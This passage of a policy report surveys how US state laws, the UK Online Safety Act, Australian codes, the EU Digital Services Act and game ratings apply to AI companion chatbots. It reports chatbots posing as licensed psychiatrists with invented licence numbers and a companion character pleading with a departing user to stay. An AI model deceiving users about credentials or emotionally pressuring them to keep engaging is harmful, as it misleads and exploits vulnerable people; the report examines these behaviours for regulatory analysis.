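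Utah also gives suppliers a defence against some claims under its professional conduct rules if they have adopted and followed a suitable written policy, according to Counsel Stack's *Utah § 58-60-118*. Future of Privacy Forum's *Chatbots in Check* explains that the policy must describe how licensed professionals took part in development and how the company regularly tests the chatbot. Involving a clinician therefore helps a company in Utah but does not exempt it from the ban in Illinois.

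The laws of 2026 mostly follow Illinois or Nevada. Maine's law bans offering therapy, including through AI, unless a licensed professional provides it, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. Rhode Island's is similar and takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *5 states restrict AI therapy chatbots in 2026* (Becker's Behavioral Health, 2026). Tennessee's law is less than a page long and restricts only the claims made about AI, but LexBlog (2026) notes that it includes a private right of action.

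The Vermont General Assembly's *H.816* (2026) has the most clinical wording. It allows a therapy chatbot to reach patients only through a research study with ethical approval or as an FDA-authorised product prescribed or recommended by a professional who oversees its use.

| State | What a company may not do | What triggers the rule | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois | Offer therapy that no licensed person conducts | Purpose of the service, or a claim | Up to $10,000 per violation |
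| Nevada | Claim to offer professional care, or program a system specifically for it | Claim or design | Up to $15,000 per violation |
| Utah | Hide that the chatbot is an AI, sell users' health data, run unlabelled advertisements in the chat | Therapy-like conversation, plus a claim or a reasonable person's belief | Up to $2,500 per violation |
| Maine | Offer therapy without a licensed professional | Purpose of the service, or a claim | Treatment as an unfair trade practice |
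| Tennessee | Present an AI system as a qualified mental health professional | Claim | Private suits |
| Vermont | Offer clinical mental health services without a professional | Clinical function, or a claim | Suits by the attorney general or private parties |

The Illinois, Nevada and Utah laws don't specify how officials should count violations. Fines that look small for a large company could become much larger if a regulator counted every user or conversation as a violation instead of counting each product once.

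### Suits for unlicensed practice

Pennsylvania has used its ordinary medical licensing law against the company behind Character.AI. The Pennsylvania Department of State filed its *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* on 1 May 2026. An investigator in Harrisburg had opened a free account, searched for "psychiatry" and picked a character called Emilie, whose description read "Doctor of psychiatry. You are her patient." Users had already interacted with Emilie about 45,500 times.

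The investigator wrote that he felt sad, empty, unmotivated and tired all the time. The chatbot mentioned depression and offered to book an assessment. When he asked whether Emilie could assess if medication would help, the chatbot answered that this was within her remit as a doctor. It then said she had attended a London medical school and practised for seven years, and gave an invalid Pennsylvania licence number.

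In its petition, Pennsylvania claims only that the company practised medicine unlawfully. The state's Medical Practice Act forbids unlicensed people to treat patients, and also to claim to practise medicine or use a title such as doctor. The state therefore doesn't have to prove that the advice was bad or that anyone was harmed. It asks the court to order the company to stop and seeks no money.

*Health Chatbot Disputes Spark Questions Of Oversight* (Payne, 2026) reports a company spokesperson's reply that users create the characters, that the characters are fictional, and that a disclaimer in every chat makes this clear. A general disclaimer is hard to reconcile with a character giving a specific licence number in answer to a direct question. The argument that users create the characters is stronger. Randi Seigel, a health lawyer, told Payne that the case raises the question of how far a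 developer must police what its users make. The petition accuses the company of "allowing" the character to pose as a doctor. If allowing this is enough, the company could be answerable for any of the more than 18 million characters its users have created.

Other companion chatbots make similar claims. *Multiple chatbots continue to pose as doctors* (White, 2026) describes a test of popular companion and role-playing services by the newsroom Spotlight PA. Chatbots on Talkie, Janitor, Kindroid, Replika and Nomi.AI all gave false Pennsylvania licence numbers when the reporter prompted them. Where a service had no ready-made doctor, the reporter created one by writing a description. Because the reporter sought out these claims, the test is weak evidence of how often ordinary users meet a false doctor, though it is good evidence that the services lacked a safeguard.

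Two suits against OpenAI object to the advice itself. CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice* (2026) reports a claim that ChatGPT broke California law by advising a man on treatment for his mental health. In Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*, parents allege that ChatGPT in effect practised medicine without a licence by designing a schedule for their daughter to taper off her anti-seizure medication. If courts accept this theory, a chatbot could break licensing law without calling itself a doctor, which would matter for companion chatbots because most of them don't need to use that title.

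### Comfort without a credential

Suppose a companion chatbot listens to and reassures a grieving user every night but never mentions a qualification. Tennessee's law would not apply, because nobody has claimed that the chatbot is a professional. Nevada's law probably would not apply either, unless officials could show that the company had programmed the chatbot specifically for professional care. Pennsylvania could not object to a false title, because the chatbot would not have used one.

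The Illinois act defines "therapeutic communication" to include offering "emotional support, reassurance, or empathy" to someone in distress, which comes close to describing this companion. But the definition covers only interactions in a clinical or professional setting. The act uses the term to restrict what licensed therapists may delegate to AI, so a therapist's chatbot may not console a client. A companion company can still argue that consoling people is not therapy.

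Vermont's wording leaves a wider gap. To count as a mental health service there, a service must work through "therapeutic communications and therapeutic decisions", and a therapeutic decision is a final clinical determination about diagnosis or treatment. Under a literal reading, a chatbot that comforts people without making such a determination provides no mental health service.

Utah's law reaches further than the others because it considers what a reasonable person would believe. It may cover products whose makers followed the FDA's advice on wording. For example, an app that uses the permitted phrase about living well with anxiety could count as a mental health chatbot in Utah, because living well with anxiety sounds very much like managing it.

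The outright bans thus fall hardest on companies that openly say they provide therapy, including those that employ clinicians and test their products. Reason Foundation's *Nevada's ban on AI therapists highlights regulation based on fear* objects that Nevada may deny residents a safe and effective treatment too early. The FDA has not yet found any generative chatbot to be a safe and effective treatment. The objection still has force against Illinois and Nevada, because neither law has an exception for a therapy chatbot that is later shown to be safe and effective, but it has much less force against Vermont.

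### From intent to impact

Bernstein would judge a chatbot by whether it affects health, rather than by whether the company intends it to. She describes three layers of harm. First, companions lack guardrails against talk of suicide, violence or sex with minors. Second, their makers design them to keep people engaged, which leads to dependence. Third, they may disrupt children's social development and weaken adults' social skills.

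Each layer would give a company one thing to demonstrate before launch: that the companion stays within guardrails, that it doesn't foster excessive use, and that it doesn't displace human relationships. Bernstein thinks only a rule that binds every company can achieve this, because a company that acts alone to make its companion less addictive will lose users to competitors.

Bernstein writes that her approach wouldn't require expanding the FDA's authority, only a wider view of which software has implications for health. She cites as precedent the recognition in 2013 that software could be a medical device even when it wasn't part of a machine such as an X-ray scanner. But that change concerned the product's form, and software still needed a medical purpose to qualify. An agency that tried to regulate companions based on their impact under the current statute would probably lose in court,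 so Congress would have to act first. Bernstein leaves open whether the FDA, the Federal Trade Commission or a new body should regulate them.

Bernstein regards recall as the most urgent tool for companions already on sale. It could work like the remote repairs car makers now send to vehicles, with an update that changes or disables the harmful feature without any action by users. Companies would have to report problems to the agency. Bernstein suggests the reports might include adverse effects and changes in how many hours people spend with the companion. She responds to critics who call this a bureaucratic burden by arguing that companies already collect such data for advertising and training.

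### Are bans for minors recalls?

Bernstein argues that bills to keep minors away from companion chatbots amount to product recalls. Her main example is the proposed federal GUARD Act, which would bar companies from offering companions to anyone under 18. She says such a bill takes an unsafe product away from children until the maker has redesigned it, but doesn't outlaw chatbots as such. She doesn't extend the argument to bills that allow parental consent, because some children would keep access under them.

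The comparison to a recall works only in part. In an ordinary recall, officials or the maker find a fault in a particular product, which can return once the fault is fixed. The GUARD Act would bar minors from every chatbot that simulates companionship, without requiring a finding that any particular one is faulty, and a company could serve minors again only if it stopped offering them companionship. That is closer to the age limit on alcohol, and Bernstein herself says these bans function as minimum age requirements. A New York bill she cites fits her argument better because it lists unsafe features, such as emotional appeals and a memory for personal information, which a company could remove while keeping the rest of the chatbot.

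Bernstein chose the word "recall" partly for tactical reasons. She first made her case in Brookings' *Why AI companions need public health regulation, not tech oversight* (2025), where she wrote plainly of banning minors' access. In the later brief, she says that calling bans recalls should ease resistance. She also points out that the FDA turns down over a third of drug applications, but most companies that resubmit eventually succeed. That is a fair answer to people who see approval as a single, final verdict. But it presupposes an agency that weighs new evidence, which a statutory age limit doesn't create.

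### What a company would have to prove

Guardrails are the easiest of Bernstein's three requirements to test, because an agency could count the dangerous replies in scripted conversations. It would be far harder to show that a companion doesn't cause suicides, because they are rare. If 30,000 people used a companion throughout a trial and none attempted suicide, the result would show with 95% confidence only that the true rate was below about 1 in 10,000. In an app with 30 million users, a rate of 1 in 10,000 would mean 3,000 attempts. The trial would also need a comparison group, because some people who don't use chatbots attempt suicide too.

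The company records how many hours people use its chatbot, but nobody has established how many are excessive, or whether the threshold is the same for a housebound adult and a schoolchild.

Testing whether a chatbot meets the requirement about human relationships would take a trial in people. The nearest precedent is the 28-day ChatGPT trial, which most recruits didn't finish. An approval trial would need a group without a companion chatbot, enough time for friendships to change, and an agreed limit on how much socialising could acceptably fall. For a trial in children, an ethics committee would also have to let researchers give some of them a product suspected of harming children.

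Under the medical model, the company would pay for these trials and the agency would check them. The agency would need staff who could repeat at least the guardrail tests, because a company has an incentive to choose test conversations its companion handles well.

Slow approval is another difficulty. According to the Brookings commentary, a medical device usually takes about seven years to reach the market. If a company changes its model every month, even a 28-day trial tests a version that is about to be replaced. Bernstein acknowledges that these products change, citing how OpenAI altered ChatGPT's responses to suicidal users, apparently under competitive pressure. She proposes monitoring each product for as long as it is in use, but does not specify which updates would need new approval.

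A workable rule would probably require the guardrail tests for every version, but new trials in people only when a company changed how the companion remembers, flatters or contacts its users. But a companion's memory of each user grows over time, so after a year every user's product would differ somewhat from the one the agency approved.

### Access to support

The main objection to taking companions away is that some people depend on them for support. Bernstein considers two versions of this objection. The first is that shy teenagers can practise social skills on a chatbot. She replies that early research finds those with weak skills the most likely to retreat to bots and the least likely to seek out real company. The second is that companions relieve loneliness, and she replies that the relief is short-lived and that heavy use makes loneliness worse. The correlation in the ChatGPT trial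 is weak support for this second reply.

She sets aside the use of AI assistants for therapy and the care of old people, where the objection is strongest. In a footnote, she mentions the students who said Replika had stopped them from attempting suicide, but she doesn't weigh what such users would lose. Adults would lose less than children under her plan, since she expects recalls for adults to focus on companions that lack guardrails, encourage suicide or induce psychosis.

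A recall can also harm users. Bernstein notes that adults in intimate relationships with companions have been greatly distressed when an update altered the character's personality. She treats this as a reason to act before more people become attached. It is equally a reason for caution with remote recalls, which would alter characters overnight by government order.

### The example app

The example app probably falls outside the licensing laws of Tennessee, Nevada and Vermont, because the company claims no qualification and the app makes no decisions about treatment. Illinois is less certain. "Feel calmer" could be a promise to improve mental health, and the company would have to argue that a daily mood check-in counts as self-help.

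In Utah, the app's conversations may well resemble those with a therapist, but the phrase "feel calmer" alone probably wouldn't lead a reasonable person to expect help with a mental health condition. If officials decided that it would, the company could keep selling the app with the required disclosures. A character that asked its user to buy it a gift would have to label the request as an advertisement.

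The "trauma therapist" that a subscriber publishes is a greater risk. By promoting it on the home page, the company would arguably be telling people in Nevada that one of its avatars is a therapist. Pennsylvania's theory would apply if the character called itself a psychiatrist or made up a medical licence number.

Bernstein's proposal would restrict the app everywhere, whatever its advertisements said. Because the app admits teenagers, the company would have to withdraw it from minors until it had evidence that the app doesn't draw teenagers away from their friends. Adults could probably keep using it, provided that the character responded safely when someone mentioned suicide.

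## Online safety codes written for social networks

Online safety laws apply whether or not a product is related to health. They require companies to manage what people encounter on their services, and legislators wrote most of them with Facebook, YouTube and TikTok in mind. On those services, people post material for others to see, and the company must assess the risks, remove illegal posts and keep the most harmful material away from children. In a private companion chat, the user exchanges messages only with the company's software.

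Taking down content, the standard remedy on a social network, achieves little in a chat with a companion bot. Deleting a post protects everyone who hasn't seen it yet, but a chatbot's message goes to one person, who has read it before anyone can report it. Moderators also judge posts one at a time, so they would miss a dependence that builds up over hundreds of harmless messages.

Lawmakers have mostly extended rules written for social networks to companion chatbots. Olunrewaju, in *How countries are regulating AI companion chatbots to protect children*, finds that Australia, the UK, California and New York generally protect users by regulating particular categories of generated content. ITIF, an American technology think tank, criticizes legislators in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (2026) for reusing age verification and outright bans, which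 it considers flawed even for social media. That criticism is too broad, because an age check works in much the same way whether a stranger or a machine wrote the material behind it. The definitions that decide which services must comply are much harder to apply to chatbots.

### Which chatbots the UK's Online Safety Act covers

The UK's Online Safety Act 2023 covers user-to-user services, where one user can encounter content that another has generated, uploaded or shared; search services, which let people search more than one website or database; and services that publish pornography. Ofcom, the communications regulator, enforces these rules but can't widen their scope.

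Two cases prompted Ofcom's *Open letter to UK online service providers regarding Generative AI and chatbots* (2024). One was the death of Sewell Setzer. In the other, users of a chatbot platform had built "virtual clones" of real people, including two dead British teenagers, Molly Russell and Brianna Ghey. Ofcom told companies that a service is user-to-user if people can share a chatbot's output with other users, talk to it in a group chat, or use a library of characters that other users have made. Ofcom treats whatever those characters generate as user-generated content and regulates it as if a person had posted it.

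The company behind such a service must assess how likely its users are to meet harmful content, take proportionate measures against it, and make it easy to report. Ofcom also expects the company to name a person accountable for compliance and to give its moderation team enough staff and training. If the service allows the most harmful types of content, the company must use "highly effective age assurance" to keep children away from that content. Asking users to type their date of birth doesn't meet that standard.

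Ofcom's *AI chatbots and online regulation* (2025) lists three conditions that together put a chatbot entirely outside the Online Safety Act. The chatbot must let users interact only with it and not with each other, must not search multiple websites or databases for its answers, and must be unable to generate pornography. Many companion apps in their simplest form would meet all three conditions.

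The Act applies to what a possessive boyfriend character generates if a hobbyist wrote the character and put it in a public library. It doesn't apply if the company's own staff wrote the same character and gave it to every subscriber privately, which is odd because the company then has far more control over it. Group chats and sharing features also bring a service under regulation, even though they at least connect users with other people, while a companion that offers only private conversations is not covered.

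Sexual role-play in text may fall into a further gap. Ofcom said in its letter that the Act's duties for pornography publishers cover images, video and audio. The provider of a private companion chatbot that writes explicit scenes but can't produce pictures or speech would therefore seem to have no duty to check users' ages.

General-purpose chatbots are harder to classify. Ofcom has acknowledged that ChatGPT occupies a grey area, and its official Mark Bunting described the regulator's approach as "case by case" (Figueiredo, 2025, *AI chatbots tackled 'case by case' under UK online safety law*). ChatGPT is doing what the Online Safety Act calls search when it looks up health advice on several websites. But it is much closer to an unregulated companion when a teenager confides in it and it answers from the model alone, and the user may not notice that it has switched from one to the other.

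### The attempt to close the gap

A scandal over Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's xAI, exposed the gap in early 2026. People had used it on the social network X to make sexualised images of others. Ofcom could investigate X, a user-to-user service, but JMW's *Non-consensual intimate images* notes that it could not investigate xAI. On 16 February the government promised to bring chatbot providers under the Act's illegal content duties, as Lewis Silkin's *Online safety reforms to be fast tracked amid rising AI risks* (2026) reports. At the end of April, Parliament passed two laws that each gave ministers a new power to make regulations.

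The first power comes from section 248 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), which adds a section 216A to the Online Safety Act. It defines an "AI service" by capability, as any internet service that can generate AI content, even if only part of the service can and however small a share of its content that is. The definition doesn't require a second user, so it would cover a companion chatbot whose conversations no other user sees. Ministers may give providers of AI services the same duties on illegal content that social networks have, and may let Ofcom demand information from them and fine them. Ministers may also exempt particular kinds of service, and will probably need to, because the definition is wide enough to include a word processor with a writing assistant.

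But the power covers only illegal AI-generated content and the use of AI services to commit or facilitate certain serious offences. Stephenson Harwood's *AI Chatbots Facing Tighter Rules Under New Laws* (2026) warns that chatbots can also generate dangerous content that is legal, such as encouragement of self-harm or suicide. Some of that encouragement may be criminal if a person gives it. The same Act includes offences of encouraging or assisting serious self-harm, as Winston Taylor's *Online Safety Regime Extended By Children's Wellbeing And Schools Act* (2026) points out. But such offences usually depend on a person's intent, and no person wrote the chatbot's message. Parliament seems to have foreseen the problem, because it expressly allowed ministers to amend the provisions of the Online Safety Act that mention bots. Flattery and emotional pressure will remain lawful whatever ministers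 do about intent.

The second power, in section 70 of the Children's Wellbeing and Schools Act 2026, suits companions better. As *Part 3 Online safety etc* sets out, ministers may require companies to keep children below a chosen age away from specified services or features to protect them from harm, whether or not the harm comes from content. Regulations could limit a child's hours on a service or close it at night. Most of the section's other examples come from social networks and concern unsolicited contact, live video and location sharing, always involving "a person who is not known to the user". That phrase fits companions poorly, because a companion is not a person and is familiar to the user after a few months. But these are only examples, so they don't prevent ministers from writing rules for chatbots.

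Ministers plan to use this second power to set a minimum age of 18 for "romantic companion" chatbots, meaning those designed to simulate sexual relationships or role-play, and to make other chatbots restrict "similar intimate functionalities" for under-18s. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology announced both measures in June in *Social media to be banned for under-16s* (2026). In July the government added that chatbots must impose breaks on users under 18, according to MLex's *AI chatbots face mandatory breaks for UK users under 18* (2026).

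None of this binds a chatbot company yet. According to the government's *Fact sheet* (2026), the first regulations on children's access are due before Parliament by the end of 2026 and due to take effect by spring 2027. Lewis Silkin's *UK online safety update* (2026) reports that ministers hoped to get them through Parliament before Christmas. The illegal content rules may take longer. The government must either lay draft regulations or report on its progress by 31 December, and Winston Taylor didn't expect the new duties before 2027. Until either set of regulations takes effect, Ofcom has no power under the Act over a private companion chatbot that doesn't search the web or produce pornography.

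### What counts as intimate

The proposed age limit for romantic companions depends on a chatbot's design and main purpose. CMS's *AI chatbots and child safety* (2026) quotes the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, as saying the limit would apply to chatbots that "primarily" offer sexual or romantic role-play. A company could evade this test in the same way as the intended use test for medical devices. It could advertise friendship, let users start the romance, and argue that romance is not the product's main purpose.

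The restriction on "intimate functionalities" should be harder to avoid because it applies to features of any chatbot, but nobody has yet defined the phrase. McStay (2026), in *Intimate Functionality*, argues that a narrow definition based on sexual role-play would miss the assistant a teenager confides in. McStay also argues that a broad definition based on emotional support would require Parliament to define empathic design in a statute, and that well-funded companies would then claim their products fell just outside the definition.

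His evidence is a 2025 survey of British teenagers aged 13 to 18, which he ran with his colleague Vian Bakir. Of the 1,279 teenagers they screened, 1,009 (79%) had used an AI companion. These users named ChatGPT most often, at 78%. Their most common reason was advice, and only about 5% mentioned romance or sex. Just over half had confided something serious or important to an AI at least once, and 7% were withdrawing into these relationships.

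The 79% figure needs care because McStay and Bakir seem to have counted nearly every teenager who uses a chatbot as a companion user. In November 2026 Ofcom published new research on chatbot use alongside *Artificial Intimacy* (2026), its discussion paper on companions. Telecompaper's *Young people leading use of AI chatbots in UK* reports from that research that 81% of 11 to 17-year-olds had used a chatbot of any kind in the previous six months. Among users aged 8 to 17, about 9% had used one for company or someone to talk to. Ofcom's survey and McStay and Bakir's covered different ages and asked different questions. McStay and Bakir's findings on romance and on confiding are more informative than their headline figure, and they support McStay's main point that a rule about romance would not cover most of the emotional use.

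McStay suggests that regulators borrow from IEEE 7014.1-2026, a technical standard whose working group he chaired. He distinguishes weak empathy, in which a system detects and responds to someone's emotional state without feeling anything, from the strong empathy that people feel for each other. He calls a functionality intimate when it makes weak empathy look like strong empathy. The standard's remedies include explaining this to users when they sign up and again during long sessions, and looking for early signs of dependency.

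McStay acknowledges that, as a legal test, this would cover almost any chatbot tuned to sound warm. It would be more useful for deciding what a company must do than which companies the law covers. Explanation is a less certain remedy, because an AI label made no significant difference in the sycophancy experiments. McStay's disclosures contain more information than such a label, but somebody should test them before ministers rely on them.

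### The investigation into Joi.com

Ofcom opened its first investigation of a companion service on 15 January 2026, against Novi Ltd, which runs the AI character site Joi.com. According to Ofcom (2026), the site had nearly 6.5 million monthly users worldwide in late 2025, including 100,000 to 300,000 in the UK.

The suspected breaches concern children's access to the site and have little to do with companionship. According to Ofcom's *Investigation into Novi Ltd’s compliance* (2026), the regulator is concerned that Novi may not have used highly effective age assurance to keep children from pornography, as section 12 of the Act requires. It also suspects that Novi failed to carry out and record an assessment of whether children can access the site, as section 36 requires. Ofcom lists the case as open.

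By choosing section 12, Ofcom is evidently treating Joi.com as a place where users can encounter one another's content. In *Investigation into AVS Group Ltd's compliance*, a case about an ordinary pornography provider, Ofcom explains that section 12 binds services under Part 3 of the Act that allow pornographic content. Part 3 covers user-to-user and search services, while Part 5 covers services that publish their own pornography. If Novi disputes that classification, the case could become the first real test of Ofcom's view that a chatbot made by a user generates user content.

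If Ofcom finds a breach, it will first send Novi a provisional decision and let the company respond. It can then order changes and impose a fine of up to £18 million or 10% of qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In the most serious cases it can ask a court to make payment companies withdraw their services or internet providers block the site. These powers would easily be enough to force a company to add an age check, but they would not help an adult who had become dependent on a character, or a teenager attached to one that never mentions sex.

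Ofcom's other cases show some of what it can achieve under the Act. In 2025 it reviewed 104 risk assessments and told 11 platforms that it had serious concerns. All 11 sent revised versions or further information. Ofcom thought Snapchat's first revision still understated the risk of illegal content, and Snapchat agreed to redo the whole assessment only when Ofcom said it was considering enforcement. AVS Group failed to answer a request for information, so Ofcom set a penalty of £300 for each day that the failure continued. A private companion app does not have to write a risk assessment for Ofcom, so Ofcom has none to challenge.

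### Australia's codes

Australia can regulate chatbots without stretching the idea of a social network to cover them. Under its Online Safety Act 2021, industry associations draft codes for different parts of the internet, and the eSafety Commissioner, the national regulator, registers those it finds adequate. Registered codes bind every company in that part of the industry. The Act also has a catch-all category, the "designated internet service", for websites and apps that are neither social media nor messaging services. A chatbot can belong to this category even if its users can't interact with each other.

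In September 2025 the Commissioner, Julie Inman Grant, registered codes on material unsuitable for children that explicitly cover AI companion chatbots, starting on 9 March 2026. In Bloomberg's *AI Chatbots Are ‘Clear Danger’ to Kids, Australian Watchdog Says* (2025), she calls chatbots that encourage suicide or hold sexually explicit conversations a "clear and present danger" to children. The codes also cover self-harm and disordered eating. A company whose companion chatbot could expose children to such material must check users' ages or stop the chatbot from producing it. Asking users to declare their own age is not enough, and a breach can cost up to A$49.5 million.

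The codes let operators choose between checking ages and changing the chatbot. A company that can show its companion won't write sexual scenes or promote self-harm may avoid the expense of an age check, and adults may avoid handing over a face scan or an identity document. But the codes share the main weakness of the British approach, because they are organised around categories of material, and messages pleading with a fourteen-year-old not to log off are neither pornography nor promotion of self-harm.

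The Commissioner has a separate power to question companies, which isn't limited to particular messages. On 23 October 2025 she sent legal notices to four companion chatbot companies: Character Technologies (Character.AI), Glimpse.AI (Nomi), Chai Research and Chub AI. The notices required them to explain what they were doing to meet the government's Basic Online Safety Expectations, a set of standards that includes protecting children. A company can be fined up to A$825,000 a day for refusing to answer a notice, but not for falling short of the expectations themselves.

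Such notices suit companions well because the most useful evidence about a companion, such as how it responds to a suicidal child or how many of its users are under 13, is on the company's servers and not on a public page. An American plaintiff would usually have to wait for pre-trial disclosure to see similar records.

Six days after the notices went out, Character.AI announced that it would stop under-18s worldwide from having open-ended chats. Australia may not have caused the change, since the company was also facing lawsuits from American families, and US senators had introduced the GUARD Act the day before. But the announcement shows that a company under pressure in several countries may prefer one global rule to a different product for each regulator. A company that sells sexual role-play to adults would lose little by adding an age check instead, so regulators shouldn't expect every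 operator to follow Character.AI.

### The EU's Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act, which has applied in full since February 2024, sorts services into layers, each with more duties than the last. A hosting service stores information that its users provide, at their request. An online platform is a hosting service that also spreads this information to the public at the users' request, unless doing so is only a minor, ancillary feature. The largest platforms and search engines form a separate layer.

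A companion company stores whatever its users type, which arguably makes it a host for their side of the conversation. As a host, it would need a way for people to report illegal content, and would have to give reasons when it removed something. The character's replies fit this category badly because they come from the company's own system rather than from a user. A host is not liable for users' illegal material that it doesn't know about, but a company would have trouble claiming that protection for sentences its own model had written.

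A public library of characters probably makes a companion service an online platform. Private storage alone doesn't, because nothing reaches the public. Article 28 requires online platforms to take appropriate and proportionate measures to give minors a high level of privacy, safety and security, and bars them from showing minors advertising based on profiling. Its wording is broader than the Australian list of harmful material, and a regulator could plausibly apply it to a character that encourages dependence. However, companies with fewer than 50 staff and an annual turnover or balance sheet of no more than €10 million are exempt, and many companion start-ups are that small.

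The European Commission's guidelines on Article 28, issued in July 2025, mention chatbots, but mainly as additions to other platforms. They advise companies not to switch such features on automatically for minors or nudge minors into using them. This advice is sensible for a social network with a built-in assistant but has little meaning for an app in which the chatbot is the whole product.

The strictest duties apply to services that average at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, once the Commission has formally designated them. The company must then assess and reduce systemic risks, including risks to minors and to users' mental well-being, and submit to independent audits. No dedicated companion app is likely to come near the threshold. Talkie would fall short even if all its users outside China lived in the EU. OpenAI, by contrast, reported about 120 million monthly EU users of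 ChatGPT's search function for the six months to September 2025, but the Commission had not designated any chatbot by the end of that year.

If ChatGPT were designated as a search engine, it would still be unclear whether the audit had to cover conversations in which it does not run a search. Meanwhile, European policy on children is moving towards age limits. Osborne Clarke's *Digital regulation* (2026) notes that an EU expert panel has recommended harmonised restrictions on children's access to social media and digital services.

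### Section 230 and the question of who is speaking

American law has no general equivalent of these codes, but courts there face the same question about authorship when deciding whether a company is protected from liability, rather than what duties it has. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided, which is why people usually can't sue a social network over another user's post. The protection does not apply when the company is itself responsible, even in part, for creating or developing the information.

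On a plain reading, a companion company is at least partly responsible for what its character writes, because it trained or chose the model, gave the character a personality and stored the memories that shape each reply. At a 2023 Supreme Court hearing in a case about YouTube's recommendations, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested, though not in a ruling, that generating content with AI goes beyond selecting what others have written and would not be protected. A company could answer that the model only responds to the user's prompts, but a character that composes a declaration of love is doing something quite different from a search engine that quotes a web page.

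Letting users publish characters brings a company under regulation in the UK, but it might help the company escape a lawsuit in the United States, where its best argument is that another user supplied the persona. The company behind Character.AI has already tried a similar argument in Pennsylvania. The argument may help only slightly, because a user who writes a two-line description of a character has not written the thousands of messages that follow.

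### The example app

The table compares the example app with a version in which each subscriber can talk only to the company's own character, assuming that neither version produces pornography or searches the web.

| Law | Company's own character only | With characters that subscribers share |
|---|---|---|
| UK Online Safety Act | Outside the Act | User-to-user service |
| Australian codes | Companion chatbot | Companion chatbot |
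| EU Digital Services Act | At most a host for users' messages | Probably an online platform |
| US Section 230 | Immunity unlikely | Some argument for immunity over shared characters |

In the UK, because users can share characters, the company would have to assess the risks to children and moderate what the "trauma therapist" generates. These duties probably do not extend to the company's own character, since its messages reach one subscriber in private and no other user helped create them. The company might therefore have to moderate a therapist character that a teenager tries once, but not the companion that talks to the same teenager every morning. It could also avoid the duties by removing the sharing feature, and would lose little revenue because subscribers pay for the daily companion.

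The planned British rules would narrow the difference between the two versions. Both are "AI services" under the new power over illegal content, and both might have to make under-18s take breaks. The minimum age of 18 for romantic companions probably wouldn't apply, because the company markets the app as a source of companionship and calm, though it might have to stop the character from flirting with teenagers. The app is also not an obvious target for the ban on social media for under-16s. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology intends the ban for platforms whose purpose is social interaction between users, and most subscribers use this app to talk to software.

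The sharing feature matters much less in Australia. With or without it, the company would have to establish whether its characters can write sexual scenes or encourage self-harm. If they can, the 13+ rating and a typed date of birth won't be enough. Shared characters make such content harder to rule out, because the company would have to test how the model responds to descriptions its own staff would never have written.

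## Games: ratings, exemptions and free speech

A companion app with no other users resembles a role-playing game more than a social network. The user chooses a character, dresses it, acts out scenes with it and may earn levels or virtual coins. Classifying companions as games would subject them to age ratings and rules on purchases. In the United States, it would also give companies a strong free speech argument against laws that restrict what their characters can say to minors.

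### Game features in five companion apps

In *Playing Games with My Heart*, Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026) examined how five companion apps keep users playing and paying. They started with a list of more than 130 apps and picked the five with the most users among those that focus on simulated relationships and let people customise their characters.

One researcher followed a script to test each app in three rounds, recording the screen. The first round covered opening an account and creating a character. In the second, the researcher explored the whole free version, sent a few messages, and tried the shops and mini-games. In the third, they bought virtual currency and a subscription, used the paid features, then cancelled. They also left each app alone for 4 and 25 hours to see what notifications it sent. The whole team annotated the first round to agree on a method. For the other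 two rounds, two people annotated each app independently, then compared notes.

The researchers counted a dark pattern wherever an interface distorted users' choices or information in a way that benefited the designer and disadvantaged the user, whether or not the designer intended it. They found 276. Of these, 87 concerned information, such as a claim that a character had "infinite" memory, and 100 concerned choices, such as a large "subscribe" button beside a tiny X. The other 89 fitted neither group. The annotators disagreed about 23.

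| App | Levels in the relationship | Daily reward | Other game features | Dark patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replika | Yes | Yes | Shop for clothes and furniture | 63 |
| Linky | Yes | Yes | Slot machines, random card draws, leaderboards | 59 |
| HiWaifu | No | No | Coins for inviting friends, character rankings | 53 |
| Paradot | Yes | Yes | "Relationship points", shop, coins for inviting friends | 51 |
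| Nomi | No | No | Virtual currency only | 50 |

All five apps have a virtual currency, which makes it harder to see what something costs in real money. It also leaves users with leftover amounts that they can spend only by returning to the app. Levels work much as they do in other games, except that the reward may be more "intimacy" with the character.

Nomi has no levels, shop or games, yet it has almost as many dark patterns as Paradot. When the researcher said they planned to unsubscribe and delete the app, Nomi's character replied, "Wait, please don't go!" and said it would miss them deeply. A rule against slot machines or daily rewards would not cover that message.

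The totals don't rank the apps by harm, because a small close button counts as much as a feature that resembles gambling. Rauh and colleagues studied a new user's experience in November 2025, using an account set up as a man looking for a female character. They can't show how a character behaves after months of conversation, when dependence would be most likely to develop. They examined the apps' design but didn't measure its effect on users.

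### What game status would bring

Two industry bodies, the Entertainment Software Rating Board (ESRB) in North America and PEGI in most of Europe, give games age ratings. The publisher of a boxed game answers questions about violence, sex, language and gambling, and supplies footage or a copy for raters to check. Most apps get their rating automatically from the developer's answers to a questionnaire. Google Play uses a shared system that produces ESRB and PEGI ratings, while Apple has its own categories, from 4+ to 18+.

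These app stores rate every app, so a companion gets an age rating whether or not it counts as a game. The rating depends heavily on what the developer reports. According to the lawsuit over Sewell Setzer's death, Character.AI was rated 12+ in Apple's store until about July 2024, when the rating rose to 17+. In 2025 Apple told developers to consider AI assistants and chatbots when reporting how often sensitive material appears in an app, but this guidance doesn't give them a way to test an open-ended character.

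A companion chatbot classified as a game could also face rules on paid random rewards. Belgium's gambling regulator has treated paid loot boxes, or packs of random virtual items, as illegal gambling since 2018. Since September 2024, Australia has rated new games that contain them at least M (not recommended for under-15s) and has restricted games with simulated gambling to adults. ESRB and PEGI put a notice on games that sell random items. Linky's card draws are obvious candidates for such rules if users can buy the currency they spend on them. The rules are unlikely to cover a subscription to a clingy character, because the user pays a known price and nothing depends on chance.

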